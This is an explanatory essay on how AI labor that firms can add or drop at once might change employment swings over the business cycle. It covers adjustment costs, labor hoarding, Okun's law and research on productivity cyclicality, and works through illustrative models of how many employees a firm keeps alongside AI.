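# Elastic AI labor and the business cycle: how AI workers that can be added or dropped at once could change employment swings

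## What elastic AI labor is and how employment moves over the business cycle

Elastic AI labor is work done by AI systems, which a firm pays for by use and can expand or cut at once, without hiring or firing costs. Recruiting people takes weeks and dismissing them can take months, and these delays affect how many people lose their jobs in a recession and how soon firms rehire them. If firms can use AI systems for part of the same work, human employment could plausibly become either steadier or more volatile over the business cycle.

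A biology project from September 2026 gives an idea of the speed involved. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, announced that Claude agents (AI programs that choose and carry out the steps of a task themselves) had found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's scientists wrote one research brief. According to the preprint figures in Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026), the search then ran for 21.5 hours without human input, across 949 agent sessions, and used 215.6 million tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies usually meter use. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They filed 19 reports for people to read. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its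 own?* (2026) reports that a Copenhagen researcher has since said the finding matched work his team had shared with Claude. That dispute is about credit and does not affect the figures for the run's size and length.

Hiring 949 people would cost about $3.9 million before wages, based on the average of $4,129 per hire that the Society for Human Resource Management, a US professional body, reported in 2016. It also reported that filling a post took 42 days on average. If a large US employer later laid off that many established staff at one site, federal law would generally require it to give them 60 days' notice.

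The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage. The 949 sessions are a count over the whole run, many may have followed one another, and a session is a piece of work, not a person. Anthropic says agents could shorten analyses that might normally take weeks or months, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), and a small team could presumably do those analyses. But hiring even ten specialists would take about six weeks and cost $41,000, and when the project ended the employer would have to find them other work or let them go.

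### Which costs disappear and which remain

In economics, an adjustment cost is what a firm pays to change the amount of an input it uses, apart from the price of the input itself. For employees, it includes the cost of advertising, interviews and training when they are hired. It also includes the firing cost when they are dismissed, which covers severance pay, legal procedure and the loss of the worker's know-how. Firms can add or drop elastic AI labor without recruitment, notice or severance.

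Elastic AI labor still has setup, integration and supervision costs. For the enzyme search, setup meant building what Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, call an autonomous harness, the software around a model that lets it work without a person directing each step. Integration is the work of connecting AI systems to a firm's own data, tools and permissions. Supervision continues for as long as the agents run. In the enzyme search, people had to read those 19 reports, and human scientists did all the laboratory experiments. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) describes a general shift of human work toward supervision, judgement and accountability.

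AI labor is most elastic in firms that have already reorganized around it, because a firm pays most of the setup cost once. A company that already has a harness can go from ten agents to nine hundred cheaply, while a company without one will be slow to expand. A firm that switches its agents off in a slump also keeps the harness for the next boom, whereas a firm that dismisses an experienced clerk has to train the next one from the beginning. Supervision costs, however, grow with the volume of work unless the firm accepts less checking.

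Firms bought flexibility long before AI by using contingent labor, meaning workers without a lasting contract, such as agency temps, fixed-term staff and freelancers. In many firms these workers are the buffer, the input that the firm cuts first in a slump and expands first in a boom, and they shield the core staff, whom the firm keeps throughout the cycle. Suppose an hour of work costs $25 from an employee and $30 from an agency, and the firm chooses the agency worker because it can end the arrangement on Friday. The extra $5 is a flexibility premium, the additional amount per unit of work that a firm will pay for an input it can drop at no cost.

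### Compute as a source of workers

Formal economic models usually represent such systems as a technology that turns compute (computing capacity, mostly specialized chips in data centers) into workers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) starts from an economy of people who each have one unit of time and differ in how much they know. Each person faces problems of varying difficulty and produces output when their knowledge exceeds a problem's difficulty. Those who get stuck can ask someone more knowledgeable, which uses up that person's time, so firms form in which less knowledgeable "workers" handle routine problems and more knowledgeable "solvers" handle the exceptions.

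Ide and Talamàs then let every firm convert compute into AI agents, all with the same level of knowledge. In their benchmark case, an agent can do whatever a human with that knowledge can do, in either role. In an earlier version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs (2024), a firm automates part of its production by renting one unit of compute for each human it replaces. This labor is elastic because the firm can stop renting. However, the total amount of compute in the model is fixed and the market sets its price, so although any single firm can add or drop agents quickly, all firms together may be unable to.

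Wages enter through the same rental price. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that mix humans and AI in any proportion. In the special case where all-human firms and all-AI firms operate side by side and neither makes a profit, the wage w and the price of AI r must satisfy

w / r = a(1) / a(0),

where a(1) is the best average output, adjusted for costs, that an all-human firm can reach, and a(0) is the same for an all-AI firm. If people are twice as productive by this measure, they earn twice the price of AI. Should that price halve while relative productivity stays put, the wage has to halve too, or the all-human firms close.

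Neither model contains the frictions of hiring. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, adds them by simulating a market of 300 human job seekers and 25 firms. People find openings slowly. When 25 people are looking and 25 posts are open, only 15 meetings take place in a period. AI workers apply to several firms every period, and their supply never runs out. A firm replaces an employee when the saving over twelve periods exceeds the firing cost, or (w − c) × 12 > F, where w is the wage, c is the cost of the AI worker and F is the firing cost. If the wage is 1 and the firing cost is 2, an AI worker at 70% of the wage saves 3.6, so the firm dismisses the employee. At 90% of the wage, the saving is only 1.2, so the firm keeps the employee.

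In Fofanah's simulation, unemployment rose more when AI was more expensive. AI priced at 70% of the human wage raised unemployment by 4.1 percentage points, while AI priced at the full human wage raised it by 9.2 points without a single dismissal. Cheaper AI led firms to expand to 312 positions, and people filled some of the new ones. At equal prices, firms had only 277 positions, and AI still filled many of the openings that came up. The simulation uses stylized parameters, fixed wages and an economy without recessions, so these figures are not a forecast. Even so, it shows how AI can lower human employment by reducing how many people firms hire, which layoff counts would not capture.

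The AI workforce could also have booms and slumps of its own. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) points out that human employment cycles last years and suggests that cycles for agents could be much faster.

### Recessions, recoveries and what gets measured

The business cycle is the irregular rise and fall of an economy's total output, usually measured as gross domestic product adjusted for inflation. Output falls from a peak to a trough in a recession, then rises again in a recovery. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organization, sets the dates of the peaks and troughs.

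When sales fall, firms can employ fewer people or cut workers' hours, and official statistics measure the two separately. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) draws on two monthly surveys, one of employers, which measures jobs, hours and earnings, and one of households, which measures unemployment. People count as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for one and have recently looked. In November 2026, 6.9 million people were unemployed, or 4.0% of the labor force, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Another 5.5 million wanted a job but had not looked in the previous four weeks or could not start, and 4.5 million were working part time because their hours had been cut or they could not find full-time work. The unemployment rate excludes both of these groups, so a slump can do considerable harm before the rate rises.

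Employment and hours are procyclical, meaning they rise in booms and fall in recessions. Unemployment is countercyclical and does the reverse. Employment volatility is the size of employment's swings around its trend. The following unemployment rates for the last three US recessions come from the household survey.

| Recession | First month | Last month | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to November 2001 | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% (June 2003) |
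| December 2007 to June 2009 | 5.0% | 9.5% | 10.0% (October 2009) |
| February to April 2020 | 3.5% | 14.8% | 14.8% (April 2020) |

Unemployment kept rising for 19 months after the 2001 recession, the mildest of the three, even though output was growing. Economists call this a jobless recovery, meaning that output recovers after a recession but employment does not. The 2020 figure reflects the pandemic closures. Most people who lost work that April were on temporary layoff and expected to return to their old jobs, so the unemployment rate fell much faster than it had after 2009.

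### Labor hoarding and Okun's law

Employment usually falls by less than output at first, in large part because of adjustment costs. A firm that expects orders to return within the year may find it cheaper to keep paying workers who are not fully busy than to dismiss them and recruit again. Keeping underused workers through a slump is called labor hoarding. Jon Fay and James Medoff tried to measure it in *Labor and Output over the Business Cycle* (1985) by asking managers at 168 US manufacturing plants about their most recent downturn. The typical plant had paid for about 8% more blue-collar hours than its production required. About half of those extra hours went to other useful work, such as maintenance, so about 4% were hoarded in the strict sense.

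Employment can fall by less than output because shorter hours and lower output per hour absorb the rest of a shock. Suppose a firm with 100 workers loses 10% of its output. It dismisses four people, cuts everyone else's hours by 3%, and accepts a 3% fall in output per hour. Together these changes account for the whole fall, since 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.97 is about 0.90. Measured unemployment will rise by even less if one of the four stops looking for work.

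Added up over an economy, this produces Okun's law, the usual relation between output and unemployment. The American economist Arthur Okun published it in 1962. In its common form,

u − u* = −β × (output gap),

where u is the unemployment rate, u* its normal level, and the output gap the percentage by which output stands above or below its trend. Okun's own figures implied a β of about 0.3. Later estimates for the United States are nearer 0.5, so that output 4% below trend goes with unemployment about 2 points above normal.

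The rule can be off by a wide margin in a given recession. US output fell by about 4% between late 2007 and mid-2009, when trend growth of 2% a year would have raised it by 3%. Under the rule, that gap of roughly 7% should have raised unemployment by 3.5 points. Unemployment actually rose by 4.5 points, because employers cut more jobs than the rule implies.

β also varies by country. In *Okun's Law: Fit at 50?* (2013), Laurence Ball, Daniel Leigh and Prakash Loungani estimated it at about 0.15 for Japan and 0.85 for Spain. They linked Japan's low figure to a tradition of lifetime employment and Spain's high one to the spread of temporary contracts. Spain is the standard example of a two-tier labor market, where some workers are costly to dismiss and others, on temporary contracts, are cheap to dismiss. If this explanation is right, the number of jobs lost for a given loss of output depends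 heavily on which kinds of labor firms can drop, and AI adds a kind that is cheaper to drop than temporary workers.

### Three competing answers

Economists could expect elastic AI labor to affect human employment in three ways, and which is right remains an open question. It may reduce swings in human employment, because firms cut AI first when sales fall and keep their people. It may instead amplify the swings, if firms that can add AI whenever they need it have less reason to keep workers they don't need in a slump or to hire more in a boom. Or each recession may remove jobs permanently, because firms use the slump to shift work to AI and do not rehire when output recovers.

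## How hiring and firing costs shape a firm's response to a downturn

The effect of AI labor on employment over the business cycle will depend partly on how firms already treat employees when sales fall. A firm can keep more workers than it currently needs (labor hoarding), dismiss people at once, or shrink gradually. Its choice depends largely on the costs of hiring and firing.

The American economist Walter Oi gave the classic account of hiring costs in *Labor as a Quasi-Fixed Factor* (1962). Economists had usually treated labor as a variable input, which firms adjust freely, and machinery as a fixed one. Oi placed labor between the two because an employer spends money on recruiting and training a worker, and loses that money if the worker leaves. The idea goes back to J. M. Clark's 1923 book on overhead costs, as Oi noted in *The Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor* (1983).

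In Oi's account, a firm hires someone only if

m ≥ w + R,

where m is what the worker yields in a year, w is the wage, and R is the cost of recruiting and training the worker, spread over the years the worker is likely to stay. Suppose that cost is $12,000, the expected stay is four years and the wage is $50,000. Ignoring interest, R is $3,000, so the firm hires only a person who will yield at least $53,000. Once it has spent the $12,000, however, it gains by keeping that person as long as the yield stays above $50,000. The yield can therefore fall by almost 6% before the firm has any reason to consider a dismissal. For a specialist who costs $60,000 to recruit and train, stays six years and earns $100,000, the cushion is about 9%. Oi's theory therefore predicts steadier employment for skilled workers than for unskilled ones.

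*Adjustment Costs in Factor Demand* (Hamermesh and Pfann, 1996), a survey of research up to the mid-1990s, divides the costs of hiring and firing into gross and net. Gross costs come from people arriving and leaving, so a firm bears them even when its headcount is constant, because it has to replace people who quit. Net costs come from changing the headcount itself, for example when a team of eight has to divide up the work of ten. Few net costs appear in company accounts, since they mostly take the form of lost output.

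### Quadratic, linear and fixed costs

A firm's response to a slump depends on the size of its adjustment costs and on how they grow with the number of people it hires or dismisses. Economists mostly use three forms of adjustment costs, which imply quite different responses.

Quadratic costs grow with the square of the change:

cost = ½ b (ΔN)²,

where ΔN is the change in the number of workers and b sets how expensive changes are. Dismissing ten people costs a hundred times as much as dismissing one, so the firm spreads a large cut over several quarters. The first small step costs almost nothing, so it also responds to every change in demand, however slight. If the losses from having the wrong number of workers are quadratic too, the firm closes a constant share of the gap each period:

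N(t) − N(t−1) = (1 − λ) × (N* − N(t−1)).

Here N* is the number of workers the firm would want if hiring and firing were free, and λ lies between 0 and 1. The higher the adjustment costs, the closer λ is to 1 and the more slowly the firm adjusts. A firm with 100 workers, a target of 80 and a λ of 0.5 shrinks to 90 workers, then 85, then 82.5.

Economists adopted the quadratic form largely for convenience. Charles Holt and colleagues used it in a 1960 study of a paint manufacturer, calling it a suitable first approximation and noting that hiring and layoff costs need not be symmetrical. According to Hamermesh and Pfann, later researchers quickly forgot both qualifications because the form made the mathematics easy and let them treat a whole economy as one large firm.

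Linear costs are a constant amount per person, H for each hire and F for each dismissal. Severance pay is the obvious example. Let V be the value to the firm of having one more worker, meaning everything it expects that person to yield in the future minus the wages it expects to pay. The firm's rule is then:

- hire if V > H;
- dismiss if V < −F;
- otherwise do nothing.

When V is between the two thresholds, in the band of inaction, the firm keeps a worker it would not hire today. Higher hiring or firing costs widen the band. If a shock pushes V outside the band, the firm hires or dismisses only enough workers to bring V back to the nearest edge. If demand rises and falls in a regular cycle, employment stays unchanged longest around the turning points, because a firm will not pay to hire people it may soon have to dismiss.

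Fixed costs, which economists also call lumpy costs, are the same however many people are involved:

cost = K if ΔN ≠ 0, and 0 if ΔN = 0.

Hamermesh and Pfann give the example of an economics department that wants to hire one assistant professor. It has to advertise, sort the applications and send a team to the annual conference to hold interviews, and it would do much the same to hire six. A firm with costs like these tolerates a small gap between the number of workers it has and the number it wants, but closes a large gap all at once.

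The following table applies the three forms to a firm with 100 workers, first in a mild slump and then in a severe one.

| Form of cost | Target falls to 96 | Target falls to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (λ = 0.5) | 98, then 97, then 96.5 | 90, then 85, then 82.5 |
| Linear (F = $10,000) | Stays at 100 | Drops to 90 and stops |
| Fixed (K = $60,000) | Stays at 100 | Drops to 80 at once |

In the linear case, V falls by $1,000 for each worker above the target. With a target of 96, V is −$4,000, which is inside the band. With a target of 80, V is −$20,000, so the firm dismisses ten people, which brings V back to −$10,000. In the fixed case, the firm loses $50 times the square of the gap each quarter and expects the slump to last a year. A gap of 4 workers would cost $3,200 over the year, far less than K, while a gap of 20 would cost $80,000.

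Quits reduce the need for dismissals. If two people leave every quarter and the firm does not replace them, the firm with linear costs goes from 90 to 80 in five quarters without another dismissal. If it foresees those departures, it will dismiss fewer than ten people at the start. In that case job seekers bear much of the harm from the slump, because the firm has stopped hiring.

### Jumps in the plant, smooth curves in the totals

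Employment at individual plants can move in jumps, even though national figures move gradually and so seem to favor quadratic costs. In *Labor Demand and the Structure of Adjustment Costs*, Hamermesh (1989) used monthly data from seven US manufacturing plants for 1983 to 1987. Employment in these plants did not respond to small shocks, but after large ones it jumped straight to a new level. A shock had to change a plant's desired employment by about 60% before the plant adjusted its workforce. In Hamermesh's later study of mechanics at seven airlines, the threshold was only about 5%. Both samples are very small, and the gap between the two results suggests that no single threshold will fit many employers.

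The evidence that employment moves in jumps has held up better. Hamermesh and Pfann reviewed about ten studies of individual employers, from Pennsylvania dairy farms to Italian manufacturers, and nearly all of them contradicted the smooth, symmetric pattern. *Dynamics of Labor Demand*, by Cooper, Haltiwanger and Willis, compares hours with headcount. The two rise and fall together across the economy but tend to move in opposite directions within a single plant, as one would expect if a plant stretches its workers' hours until it finally hires, then lets hours drop back. Cooper and colleagues could not explain the plant data without linear or fixed adjustment costs.

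Total employment looks smooth because plants make their sudden staffing changes at different times. Imagine 1,000 equally sized plants that each cut a fifth of their staff when they reach a threshold. If 50 plants reach it each month, total employment falls by a steady 1% a month, although no plant is shrinking gradually. Hamermesh makes the same point with a simulation in *Aggregate Employment Dynamics and Lumpy Adjustment Costs*. He built artificial national totals from firms that adjust only in jumps, and standard statistical methods led to the same conclusions from these totals as from the real figures.

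Annual data hide the jumps in a similar way. If a plant leaves its headcount unchanged in any given month with probability φ, an observer who checks every M months will see a change with probability 1 − φ^M. If φ is 0.8, the plant changes its headcount in only one month out of five, but an annual survey will record a change 93% of the time.

Doubling the size of a shock doubles job losses if adjustment costs are quadratic, but it can more than double them if firms adjust in jumps at thresholds. A mild slump may leave most firms inside their bands, while one twice as deep can push many of them out together. Job losses in past mild recessions may therefore be a poor guide to losses in severe ones.

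### How large the costs are

Researchers have measured adjustment costs by adding up what firms spend and by inferring the costs from how firms behave, and the results differ considerably. Some of the accounting studies that Hamermesh and Pfann reviewed put the cost of replacing an average worker at as much as a year's pay, not counting disruption to production. The cost was very low in unskilled jobs with high turnover and rose steeply with skill, and hiring cost more than dismissal.

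Studies of behavior imply much smaller costs. Studies using national or industry totals put adjustment costs at about 1% of payroll in each period. Employment typically changes by about 5%, so each job added or cut costs roughly 20% of a year's pay. Fabio Schiantarelli and Alessandro Sembenelli estimated from 305 British manufacturers that raising employment cost almost 1% of payroll, while an equal cut cost only 0.2%. By the same arithmetic, that is about 20% of a year's pay per hire and 4% per dismissal. But in a sample of 52 large Italian firms, cutting jobs cost more than adding them.

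A more recent survey found costs near the lower figures. Marc Blatter, Samuel Muehlemann and Samuel Schenker reported in 2012 that Swiss firms spent 10 to 17 weeks' wages, or 19% to 33% of a year's pay, on hiring a skilled worker. The estimates from national totals deserve less weight than the surveys because they assume the quadratic form that the plant data contradict. Replacing a skilled employee probably costs several months' pay in the usual case, with costs near a full year's pay confined to fairly specialized jobs.

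The speed of adjustment also varies between countries. Within a year of a shock, large British manufacturers had made about a fifth of the eventual change in employment, Spanish ones less than a sixth, and a sample of American firms nearly five-sixths. These estimates assume gradual adjustment too, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the difference between the United States and Europe is too large for that assumption alone to explain.

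### Whether to keep one worker through a slump

A simple example shows how these costs can lead a firm to hoard labor. A worker brings in 130 per quarter in good times and 85 in bad times, and the wage is 100 in both. A slump has just begun and has a 0.25 chance of ending each quarter, so it will last four quarters on average (1 / 0.25). Keeping the worker costs the firm 15 per quarter, or 60 over the expected length of the slump. Dismissing the worker costs 40 in severance now and 40 in recruitment and training when demand returns, or 80 in total, so the firm keeps the worker.

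Without severance, dismissal costs only the 40 for rehiring. That is less than 60, so the firm dismisses the worker. In general, and ignoring interest and quits, the firm hoards if

(w − m) / p < F + H,

where m is now the yield in bad times, p is the chance of recovery each quarter, F is the firing cost and H is the cost of rehiring. With severance, the firm will keep anyone who yields more than 80 in the slump. Without it, the worker has to yield more than 90. Severance therefore decides the outcome only for workers between 80 and 90. The firm keeps those above 90 even if dismissal is free, and dismisses those below 80 in spite of the severance.

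The firm's expectations matter as much as its costs. With severance in place, the firm keeps the worker if it expects the slump to last less than about 5.3 quarters. Without severance, the limit is about 2.7. Past losses should not affect the decision. After six bad quarters the firm will have lost 90 on this worker, more than a dismissal would have cost at the start, but it should still keep the worker for a seventh if the chance of recovery remains 0.25. It should dismiss the worker only if it becomes more pessimistic. If it lowers its estimate of p to 0.15, for example, the expected further loss rises to 100, which is more than dismissal costs. Firms that hoard workers in the first months of a recession can therefore dismiss many of them later, even if sales fall no further, because the delay in recovery has made them more pessimistic.

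### Steadier employment at an uncertain level

The same severance payment can also prevent a hire. Suppose a second worker would yield 103 per quarter in a boom, a gain of 3 for the firm, and booms last 20 quarters on average. The firm would gain 3 × 20 = 60 over the boom. If hiring costs 40 and dismissal is free, it comes out 20 ahead and hires. If it also expects to pay 40 in severance when the boom ends, it would lose 20, so it does not hire. Severance makes employment steadier by preventing both the first worker's dismissal in the slump and the second worker's hiring in the boom. Whether it raises or lowers average employment depends on which effect is larger.

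Bentolila and Bertola (1990), in *Firing Costs and Labour Demand*, modeled a single firm with linear costs, a fixed wage and randomly fluctuating demand, using realistic values for the largest European economies. In their model, firing costs discouraged firing slightly more than hiring and slightly raised average employment in the long run. An important reason is that a firm has to pay severance when it dismisses a worker, but might not pay it until years after hiring one, or ever if the worker quits. At an interest rate of 2% a quarter, a severance payment of 40 due in 20 quarters counts as only about 27 in the hiring decision.

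Bentolila and Bertola argued that high firing costs only partly explained why European employment had performed so poorly since the first oil shock of the 1970s. Growth had also become slower and less certain, and fewer workers were quitting. The example above shows why growth matters. Severance raises the yield at which hiring pays from 102 to 104 when booms last 20 quarters, and from 104 to 108 when they last only ten. The same law therefore deters more hiring when firms expect to need dismissals soon.

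Hopenhayn and Rogerson (1993), in *Job Turnover and Policy Evaluation*, reached the opposite conclusion about average employment. They modeled a whole economy in which firms open, grow, shrink and close as their fortunes change, and fitted it to data on individual firms. They then imposed a tax of one year's wages on every job a firm eliminates. Employment fell by about 2.5%, and households suffered a loss equivalent to more than 2% of their consumption. In the model, the tax discourages people from starting firms and leads existing firms to keep workers who would produce more at growing firms.

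The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Bentolila and Bertola asked how one existing firm behaves at a given wage and left out the firms that never open. Hopenhayn and Rogerson's approach is more complete for studying average employment across an economy, but their result depends on the cost being a tax. Edward Lazear pointed out in 1990 that if the money goes to the dismissed worker, as severance pay does, employers and workers can in principle offset the cost by agreeing on a lower starting wage. Notice periods, legal fees and lost know-how are harder to offset this way, because the worker does not receive what the firm loses.

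Theorists disagree much less about volatility than about average employment. Firing costs make a firm respond less to both good and bad shocks, whatever their effect on average employment. Even if Hopenhayn and Rogerson are right about the average, their result doesn't imply that lower firing costs would help workers in a recession, because their model has shocks to individual firms but keeps the economy as a whole steady.

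### The change in US productivity since the 1980s

If adjustment costs lead firms to hoard labor, output per hour should fall in recessions, so labor productivity should be procyclical. If those costs fell, productivity should become less procyclical, and employment should move more for a given change in output. Both changes happened in the United States in the 1980s.

Galí and van Rens (2020), in *The Vanishing Procyclicality of Labour Productivity*, compared US private-sector data for 1948 to 1984 with data for 1985 to 2015, after removing long-run trends. The correlation of output per hour with output fell from 0.63 to 0.07, and its correlation with total hours worked fell from 0.23 to −0.43, so in the later period productivity tended to be high when hours were low. They attributed the change to lower hiring costs and built a model to test whether those could explain it.

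In the model, firms can get more work done by hiring or by asking employees for more effort. Hiring costs rise more than proportionally with the number of hires, while changing effort has no adjustment cost. When hiring is expensive, firms rely on changes in effort, which official statistics do not record, so measured output per worker rises in booms and falls in slumps. When hiring becomes cheaper, firms change the number of workers instead.

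Galí and van Rens linked the fall in hiring costs to a decline in turnover. The share of workers who left employment each month fell from about 4% in the early 1980s to 2% in the mid-1990s, possibly because better information had improved matches between workers and jobs. Firms had fewer leavers to replace, so they recruited less, and each hire cost less. In the model, this reduces total hiring costs from 3% of output to about 1%. The table compares the results with the data, measuring productivity as output per worker.

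| | Data to 1984 | Data from 1985 | Model, high turnover | Model, low turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of productivity with output | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Correlation of productivity with employment | 0.29 | −0.13 | 0.01 | −0.24 |
| Size of employment swings relative to output swings | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

The model predicts the direction of every change correctly and accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in employment's swings relative to output. With no hiring costs, employment would swing 0.95 times as much as output. The fall in costs from 3% to 1% is calculated in the model from turnover, not measured directly.

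Employment became more volatile only relative to output. Its typical swing around trend shrank from 1.66% to 1.20%, because output had become much steadier. If the theory is right, lower hiring and firing costs made employment more sensitive to a given recession, but recessions in this period were milder, which hid the effect in the employment figures.

Galí and van Rens also looked for direct evidence that effort had become steadier. Effort is hard to observe, so they used workplace injuries per hour worked in manufacturing, which earlier research had found to rise when people work harder. After 1995, swings in the injury rate were between 27% and 57% of their earlier size, depending on how they removed the trend. Injuries also depend on machinery and safety rules, so this evidence is suggestive at best, but it was a fair test because they had not designed the model to match it.

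Fernald and Wang (2016), in *Why Has the Cyclicality of Productivity Changed?*, found the same change in productivity and traced it to nearly the same source. They estimated utilization, or how intensively firms use their workers and machines, and removed its effect from total factor productivity, the output that growth in labor and capital does not account for. The remainder was negatively correlated with hours both before the break (−0.46) and after it (−0.55). The shift therefore came mainly from utilization, which had begun to vary much less over the cycle. Fernald and Wang differ from Galí and van Rens on why utilization became less variable.

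If changing the number of workers had become cheaper, firms should have relied more on headcount and less on the length of the working week. In Wang, in *Vanishing Procyclicality of Productivity?*, industry data show the reverse, with employment becoming less volatile relative to hours per worker. Fernald and Wang concluded that flexibility probably played some part but could not be the whole explanation. They pointed to two other causes:

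- Production moved from manufacturing, where utilization varies a lot, to services, where it varies less. They conceded that this happened too gradually to explain a sharp break in the mid-1980s.
- Swings in demand became smaller relative to changes in technology. Higher demand raises hours and utilization together, which makes productivity procyclical, while better technology raises productivity and at first reduces hours.

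Galí and van Rens answered some of these objections. They argued that a different mix of shocks cannot explain why the economy's response to the same kind of shock also changed. They regarded hours per worker as costly to adjust too, because most people work close to 40 hours a week by custom, so more volatile hours need not contradict their explanation. They also found that the industries where productivity became less procyclical were those where employment's relative swings grew most.

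Evidence from other countries is mixed. Galí and van Rens found no similar reversal elsewhere, which fits their account, since the large fall in turnover also seems to be specific to the United States. But Fernald and Wang cite research that found no clear relation across countries between changes in productivity and changes in labor market institutions. In Germany, productivity rose in recessions from the 1970s on but fell in the one that began in 2008. Lower hiring costs probably explain part of the American change, but the evidence is too weak to say how much.

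Both data sets stop in 2015. US output per hour rose in the 2020 recession while hours worked fell sharply, which fits the pattern since the 1980s, but that recession is a poor test. Pandemic closures hit low-paid service jobs hardest, and losing those jobs raises average productivity even if no firm changes its employment practices. The United States has not had a recession since, so there has been no ordinary downturn to test whether firms now hoard less labor than they did in 2008.

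## What changes when a firm can use AI labor alongside employees

With elastic AI labor, a firm can have AI do part of the work in good times and switch it off when sales fall, instead of hoarding or dismissing employees in a slump. Whether this protects its employees depends mainly on how the price of AI compares with the wage. The calculations below illustrate the firm's decision with invented numbers, not estimates for real firms.

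### What a firm will pay for labor it can switch off

Take the worker from the hoarding example, who yields 130 a quarter in good times and 85 in bad times at a wage of 100. If good and bad quarters are equally common and the firm keeps the worker throughout, it gains 30 in half the quarters and loses 15 in the other half, so it earns 7.5 a quarter on average. Now suppose an AI system does the same work equally well at a price of c. The firm runs it only in good quarters and earns (130 − c) / 2 on average. The two options are equally profitable when

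(130 − c) / 2 = 7.5, so c = 115.

The firm will therefore pay up to 15% more for the AI than for the employee. This is the flexibility premium. In general,

premium = (w − m) × (1 − g) / g,

where w is the wage, m is the yield in a bad quarter and g is the share of quarters that are good.

If four quarters out of five are good, the premium falls from 15 to 3.75. US expansions since 1945 have lasted about five years on average and recessions less than one, so recessions alone would justify only a small premium. But firms lose orders much more often than economies shrink, and those losses add to the premium. Wider swings also raise it. A worker who yields 140 or 75 earns the firm the same 7.5 on average, but the firm would pay up to 125 for AI that it can switch off.

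Firms already pay such premiums for agency workers. Folta and Foote (1999), in *Temporary Employees as Real Options*, explained them with the theory of options, which are rights to do something without an obligation. Temps act as a buffer and also let a firm try people out before hiring them permanently, while AI provides only the buffer.

Presidente (2017), in *Labor Services At Will*, derived a similar premium for industrial robots. In this model, a firm has to assign employees before it knows how costly each task will be, but it can assign robots afterwards. The two are equally profitable when

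r / w = exp(ε(1 − f)σ² / 2),

where r is the rental price of a robot, σ measures the size of the cost shocks, ε measures how easily the firm can shift production between tasks, and f is the share of the firm's units that can adjust their staff freely. With ε = 2, σ = 0.3 and no such units, a firm will pay 9% more for robots. If half the units can adjust freely, the premium is about 5%, and if all of them can, it disappears. The model treats the initial cost of automation as already paid. A firm that buys AI by use does not own an idle machine in a slump, so this argument should apply to AI at least as well as to robots.

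### How many employees to keep

A larger firm has to decide how many employees to keep and how much work to leave to AI. Let H be the number of staff and D the amount of work demanded in a quarter, measured in the number of employees it would occupy. The firm chooses H before it knows D. It pays every employee whether or not there is enough to do, and buys AI for any work left over, so its expected cost is

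wH + c E[max(D − H, 0)].

One more employee costs w for certain and saves c only in quarters when demand exceeds H. The firm should therefore add employees until

P(D > H) = w / c.

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after the seller who has to order newspapers before knowing how many customers will come.

Suppose D is equally likely to take any value between 80 and 120, and the wage is 100. The formula becomes H = 120 − 40 × (100 / c), which gives the following results.

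| Price of AI | Core staff | Average work done by AI | Average number of idle staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 125 | 88 | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| 105 | 82 | 18.1 | Less than 0.1 |
| Below 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

As AI gets cheaper, human jobs become steadier and fewer. If demand falls to 90 workers' worth of labor, a firm with 100 employees has ten more than it needs and may dismiss them if the slump drags on. A firm with 82 employees still needs some AI, so it has no reason to dismiss anyone, but it also hires nobody when demand rises to 120.

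AI works as a buffer only while it costs more than an employee. If its price falls from 105 to 95, the ideal core staff drops from 82 to zero, as the last row of the table shows. Firing costs would delay the dismissals, but the firm would have no reason to fill a vacancy.

For some tasks, AI is already far below that threshold. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and AI agents on the same tasks from several occupations. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents built on two models that are now old cost $0.94 and $2.39. Even at $2.39, the agent is cheaper unless any checking and correcting of its work costs more than about 90% of what a person would charge. AI is therefore more likely to serve as a buffer in work where it often fails or needs a lot of correction. If it improves at such a task, its cost including corrections can fall below the wage, and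 the firm will then want to use it permanently.

The formula also assumes that AI is always available at the same price, but the economy's total AI capacity may be fixed in the short run. *Managing Supply in the On-Demand Economy* studied a similar problem for services that combine full-time employees with contractors, when the manager doesn't know how many contractors will be available. Suppose AI costs 125 per unit of work but is unavailable 5% of the time, and each unit left undone costs the firm 300. The average cost of relying on AI rises to about 134, and the core staff rises from 88 to 90. The firm therefore keeps slightly more employees when AI is unreliable, but the effect is small unless failures are frequent or very expensive.

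A more important assumption is that cheaper AI does not bring in more work. In the example, when the price of AI falls from 200 to 105, the firm's total cost falls by about 8%. Suppose the firm passes this saving on to customers, and each 1% cut in its prices raises sales by about 2%. The firm then grows by 19%, and its core staff is 97 instead of 82, close to the original 100. If customers respond more strongly, the firm can end up employing more people than before.

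Fofanah found the same pattern in the simulated job market, where AI cost 70% of the wage. Introducing AI raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points when demand responded weakly to price (an elasticity of 1.5). When demand responded very strongly (an elasticity of 8), the increase was only 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The lower elasticities are probably more realistic for the whole economy, because an industry in which every firm cuts prices can't gain customers from rivals the way a single firm can.

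### Work that AI can only partly replace

Suppose people have to do 30% of the firm's work and AI can do the rest. While AI costs more than the wage, this requirement changes nothing, because that 30% never takes more than 36 people and the firm has at least 80 employees. Once AI costs less than the wage, the firm keeps employees only for the work AI can't do, which takes 36 people in the best quarters and 24 in the worst. Whether the firm keeps all 36 in a slump again depends on hiring and firing costs. Cheap AI can therefore reduce the number of jobs without making the remaining ones steadier.

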